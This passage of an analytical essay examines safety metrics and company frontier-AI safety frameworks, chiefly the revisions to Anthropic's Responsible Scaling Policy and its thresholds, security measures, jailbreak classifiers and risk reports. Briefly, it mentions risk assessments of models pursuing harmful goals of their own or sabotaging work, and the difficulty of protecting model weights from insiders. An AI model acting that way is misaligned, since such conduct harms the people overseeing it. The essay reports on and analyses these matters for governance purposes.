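Critics of these metrics can underestimate how long better ones take to develop. California started collecting disengagement reports in 2014, when few people had tested self-driving cars on public roads. If the state had waited for an agreed measure of safety, the public might have had no regular figures for years. The reports at least showed who was testing and how far their cars had driven.

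New York's audits have been useful in a similar way. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the problems with pooling and missing data only because the law had made employers publish something. They released their dataset and code for other researchers to build on. An impact ratio below 0.8 also gives applicants and regulators a reason to ask questions, even if a higher ratio proves little.

An imperfect number is most useful when its errors are similar for everyone. If every company's figure is 10% too high, people can still tell which company is doing better. The errors in the New York ratios vary because employers pool their data in different ways. Suppose one employer publishes a pooled ratio of 0.89 when the ratio for the job on offer is 0.75, while a second publishes an accurate 0.80. An applicant who wants the fairer employer will wrongly choose the first, whereas guessing without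 any figures would be right half the time.

People can also stop looking for a better metric once they have a convenient one. Gerchick and colleagues found a software company claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently didn't report how many applicants were in each group. News reports had made similar claims about the law. A narrower name, such as "selection-rate comparison" instead of "bias audit", might have reduced this misunderstanding.

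Regulators can often keep the convenient metric and publish the data behind it. New York could require employers to report how many people in each group applied for each type of job and how many the tool selected. Employers need those counts to calculate the ratio anyway, so reporting them should take little extra work where they are already recorded by job. Ratios for jobs with few applicants would still vary widely by chance, but readers could choose which similar jobs to combine.

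## Company safety thresholds and what happened when models came close

New York City defined the ratio that employers have to publish, but each AI developer picks its own safety thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what to do when a model comes close to one. Anthropic has the longest public record with such a framework. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had one, and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Anthropic still listed the July text, version 3.4, as current on 2 December 2026. In those three years the company moved from strict conditions on training and release to public goals on which it grades itself.

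### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have a certain safeguard in place if a model reaches a certain capability. For instance, if a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must already have filters that reliably block such help. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on the condition, since the developer has to do little until a model meets it.

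The developer has to recognize when a model has the capability, test often enough to notice in time, know which safeguard to build, and hold the model back if that safeguard isn't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

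Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It expected that no single company could put some of those safeguards in place alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards were needed.

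### What the thresholds achieved

The clearest success was in blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that to meet the ASL-3 requirements, it developed more accurate classifiers, which screen both users' requests and the model's answers. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, believes the company would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without a policy like it. The work depended on many departments with other priorities, and a published requirement gave somebody grounds to insist on it. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners selling the models had to run the same checks. Karnofsky is an insider with a stake in the policy's reputation, but his account is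 more credible because he also doubts whether this goal deserved all the effort it received.

The effect on security was more mixed. Staff concentrated on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the limit were ten megabytes per second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice. Karnofsky thinks the focus on weights was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from many duller security improvements. Similarly, the firm in the multitask example neglected work that its score left out.

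The policy also influenced other companies and lawmakers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and several laws now require large developers to publish such a framework.

### Revisions made when a requirement became awkward

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had let its teams get better at drawing out what the model could do. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed testing.

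A three-day delay is trivial, and the reason is plausible. But the company could have allowed itself a short extension with a published explanation. Instead it doubled the interval from three months to six, and a model can improve a good deal in that extra time.

The same review disclosed more serious shortcomings that an outsider would have struggled to detect. Some evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so they might have understated the model's abilities. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of these shortcomings had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better compliance tracking.

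The next case concerned which attackers the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders in general, and it activated ASL-3 eight days later. It called the revision minor. Karnofsky says that staff had understood the standard in different ways, and that stopping a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights would have been unrealistic in the time available.

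If Anthropic had always meant the narrower standard, the footnote only clarified it. But a reader who saw that the policy excluded one group of insiders could reasonably assume it covered the others, and would see the footnote as lowering the requirement just before the company had to meet it.

A third revision removed a threshold when it was becoming hard to show that models had not crossed it. The threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the duty. Anthropic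 had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as a precaution, so it had done much of the work of an affirmative case without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Why Anthropic abandoned the original design

Anthropic had expected its tests to show fairly clearly when a model crossed a threshold. In biology, its models began to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity". A long trial in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

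Anthropic handled the ambiguity by activating ASL-3 as a precaution, but this undermined another purpose of the thresholds, persuading governments and competitors to act. A company that adopts a safeguard only because it can't rule out a danger doesn't have strong evidence of the danger to show anyone else.

The higher levels raised a different difficulty, because staff generally understood them to require protection against hackers working for governments. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strongest level of protection is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the requirements in time without pausing development, possibly for years.

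This made the assessments less trustworthy. Suppose staff think there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. They could report that uncertainty if nothing depended on the answer, but if a finding of "crossed" would halt the company's main business, they have a strong motive to resolve the doubt in the company's favour. Karnofsky describes feeling great pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he did not believe the company had made an unreasonable decision. GovAI also lists this perverse incentive among the reasons for the rewrite.

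Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This may be true, but a company that simply didn't want to stop would say the same thing, so the argument needs more outside scrutiny than most.

### What version 3 put in place of the thresholds

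Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this structure:

| If AI systems could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
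| Stand in for the few experts who can develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses | Make the same argument for well-funded groups |
| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves and the company's own insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |

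The left-hand column still contains thresholds, but the promise to pause is gone. The recommendations are demanding, though "strong argument" is a broad principle. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the company went ahead with them. They also cover models it uses only internally if these might add significant risk. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's non-binding goals, each meant to be ambitious but achievable.

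### The roadmap's own record

On 2 April 2026, about five weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic marked two goals as achieved. One was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security, and the other was to write an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is easy to verify, but it doesn't make the model weights harder to steal. The company then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects, so meeting the original goal may have been useful mainly as a first step.

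A third goal was a better test. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

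This goal measured a result against a benchmark provided by outsiders, but the benchmark depended on how hard those outsiders tried. An automated system that found 12 serious jailbreaks would beat bounty hunters who found 10 but lose to hunters who found 15. A company could improve its chances by offering smaller prizes. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, but it ran both sides of the comparison and judged the outcome.

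Karnofsky argues that a public goal can motivate staff even when the company risks only embarrassment by missing it. The three completed goals are consistent with this, but they can't show how the company would behave if meeting a goal required a large sacrifice, which is when the old promise to pause was supposed to matter.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October version of the roadmap added a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

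### A threshold that Anthropic said it had reached

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was tested in practice in November 2026. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

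Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain. Because yearly gains multiply, doubling the rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

The baseline has changed since February. Version 3.0 referred to the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024, while version 3.4 requires double the fastest extended rate seen before AI contributed much to research, as well as double the rate the company would otherwise expect. If progress averaged 1 unit a year but reached 1.3 in its fastest period, double the average is 2 units a year and double the peak is 2.6. The new baseline is a better test of whether AI caused a speed-up, but it probably also makes the threshold harder to reach.

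In August 2026, Anthropic's public Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR reviewed the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 rather than 2 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference far too small to measure reliably. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's own later estimate as a rough doubling, with a range of about 1.3 to 3.

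People with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about whether the July models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had, but agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

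On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true, because the later one was about a trend rather than a single model.

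The declaration gives some support to Karnofsky's theory that a company will report more honestly if honesty doesn't force it to stop. Under the old policy, a very similar threshold would have required safeguards that the company thought it couldn't build. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal liability. Outside scrutiny and securities law may have had as much effect as the softer policy.

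Outsiders still can't check the forecasts behind the declaration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, though it discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

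### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that it did. People relied on the old policy when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

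Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The second version also had an escape clause saying the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Hubinger has since explained that the earlier comments were about where the lines were, not whether they could move. Mowshowitz points out that the escape clause covered a competitor going first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross first.

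Habryka called Anthropic's old policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz thought it much better to announce the change early than to break the promise quietly later. Neither wanted Anthropic to keep the policy merely because it had promised to, but both think a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even with good reason, because otherwise nobody can rely on the next one. Karnofsky cites the angry reaction to revisions as a reason to avoid rigid commitments. Mowshowitz replies that the prospect of that anger gave the commitments their force.

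Other critics considered the change's political effects. I.M.J. McInnis, in a reply to Karnofsky that Mowshowitz quotes, objected to treating the lack of political will as a given when frontier developers help create it. McInnis argued that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up useful precautions, the company should have said so loudly and called for a general pause. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that would cause alarm.

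Anthropic has since moved some way towards McInnis's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. But he still regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that staff had made the old commitments sound firmer than they were, and that this deserved criticism. But Thomas saw one benefit in the failure, which was that companies had tried precise thresholds voluntarily and discovered how hard it is to set them years ahead, before any government had written them into law.

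GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were negative about version 3 at first but became more positive. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had doubted that it would ever pause. Keeping the promise and using the escape clause would have given Anthropic a motive to play down the extra risk from its own models, so they preferred an open change with more reporting. They also value version 3's coverage of internal models and its new promise to make a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards where the costs are comparable.

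Williams and Freund's main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest promises the company could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Both would be measurable and fairly cheap. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

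### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had loosened its own framework earlier, in April 2025. It reduced its four risk levels to two, "high" and "critical", and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

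Google DeepMind's revisions weakened some commitments and strengthened others. In February 2025 it recommended a level of security for each of its thresholds, but said that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of advanced models. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion that same year.

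In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The following month, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction. The company had set that level below its safety threshold.

All three companies had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, and all three made at least some safeguards depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's explanation is therefore unlikely to be just an excuse for its own rewrite. But competing companies share an interest in looser promises, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent regulators would be.

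### Measurable, unachievable or voluntary

The record is weak evidence against measurable obligations. When Anthropic missed a deadline by three days, the breach was clear, and it built the ASL-3 safeguards it had described in detail. It struggled with the capability thresholds, most of which were not fully measurable because no agreed score determined whether a model had crossed them. Even the doubling of AI progress, which sounds precise, depended on an estimate with a wide range.

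A developer could make such a threshold more useful by promising to act without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. For example, it could add safeguards once independent evaluators put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold above 10%. The safeguards would then begin earlier and more often, and the developer would keep the promise only if it could afford them.

Unachievable requirements did more damage. ASL-3 and the higher levels were part of the same voluntary Anthropic policy, but Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements and abandoned the higher ones, which it thought it couldn't meet without stopping. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had also described ASL-3 much more fully. Still, Karnofsky's account of the pressure on assessments gives a believable reason why requiring an impossible safeguard can distort the assessments that trigger the requirement.

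Making the policy binding would have solved only part of this. A regulator might also have extended the testing interval or narrowed the security standard, but the developer wouldn't have made that decision itself. A law covering every frontier developer would have weakened the argument about competitors, at least where it applied. But it wouldn't have made the strongest security achievable, so the regulator would still have had to choose between stopping every developer and accepting weaker security.

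Anthropic's latest decision shows both the value and the limits of leaving such decisions to companies. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. In April, Mowshowitz had pledged to admit being wrong if the company paused for an extended period at real cost, and it is too early to say whether this pause will qualify. Pausing general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training new models or using them internally, and Anthropic can end its voluntary pause whenever it chooses.
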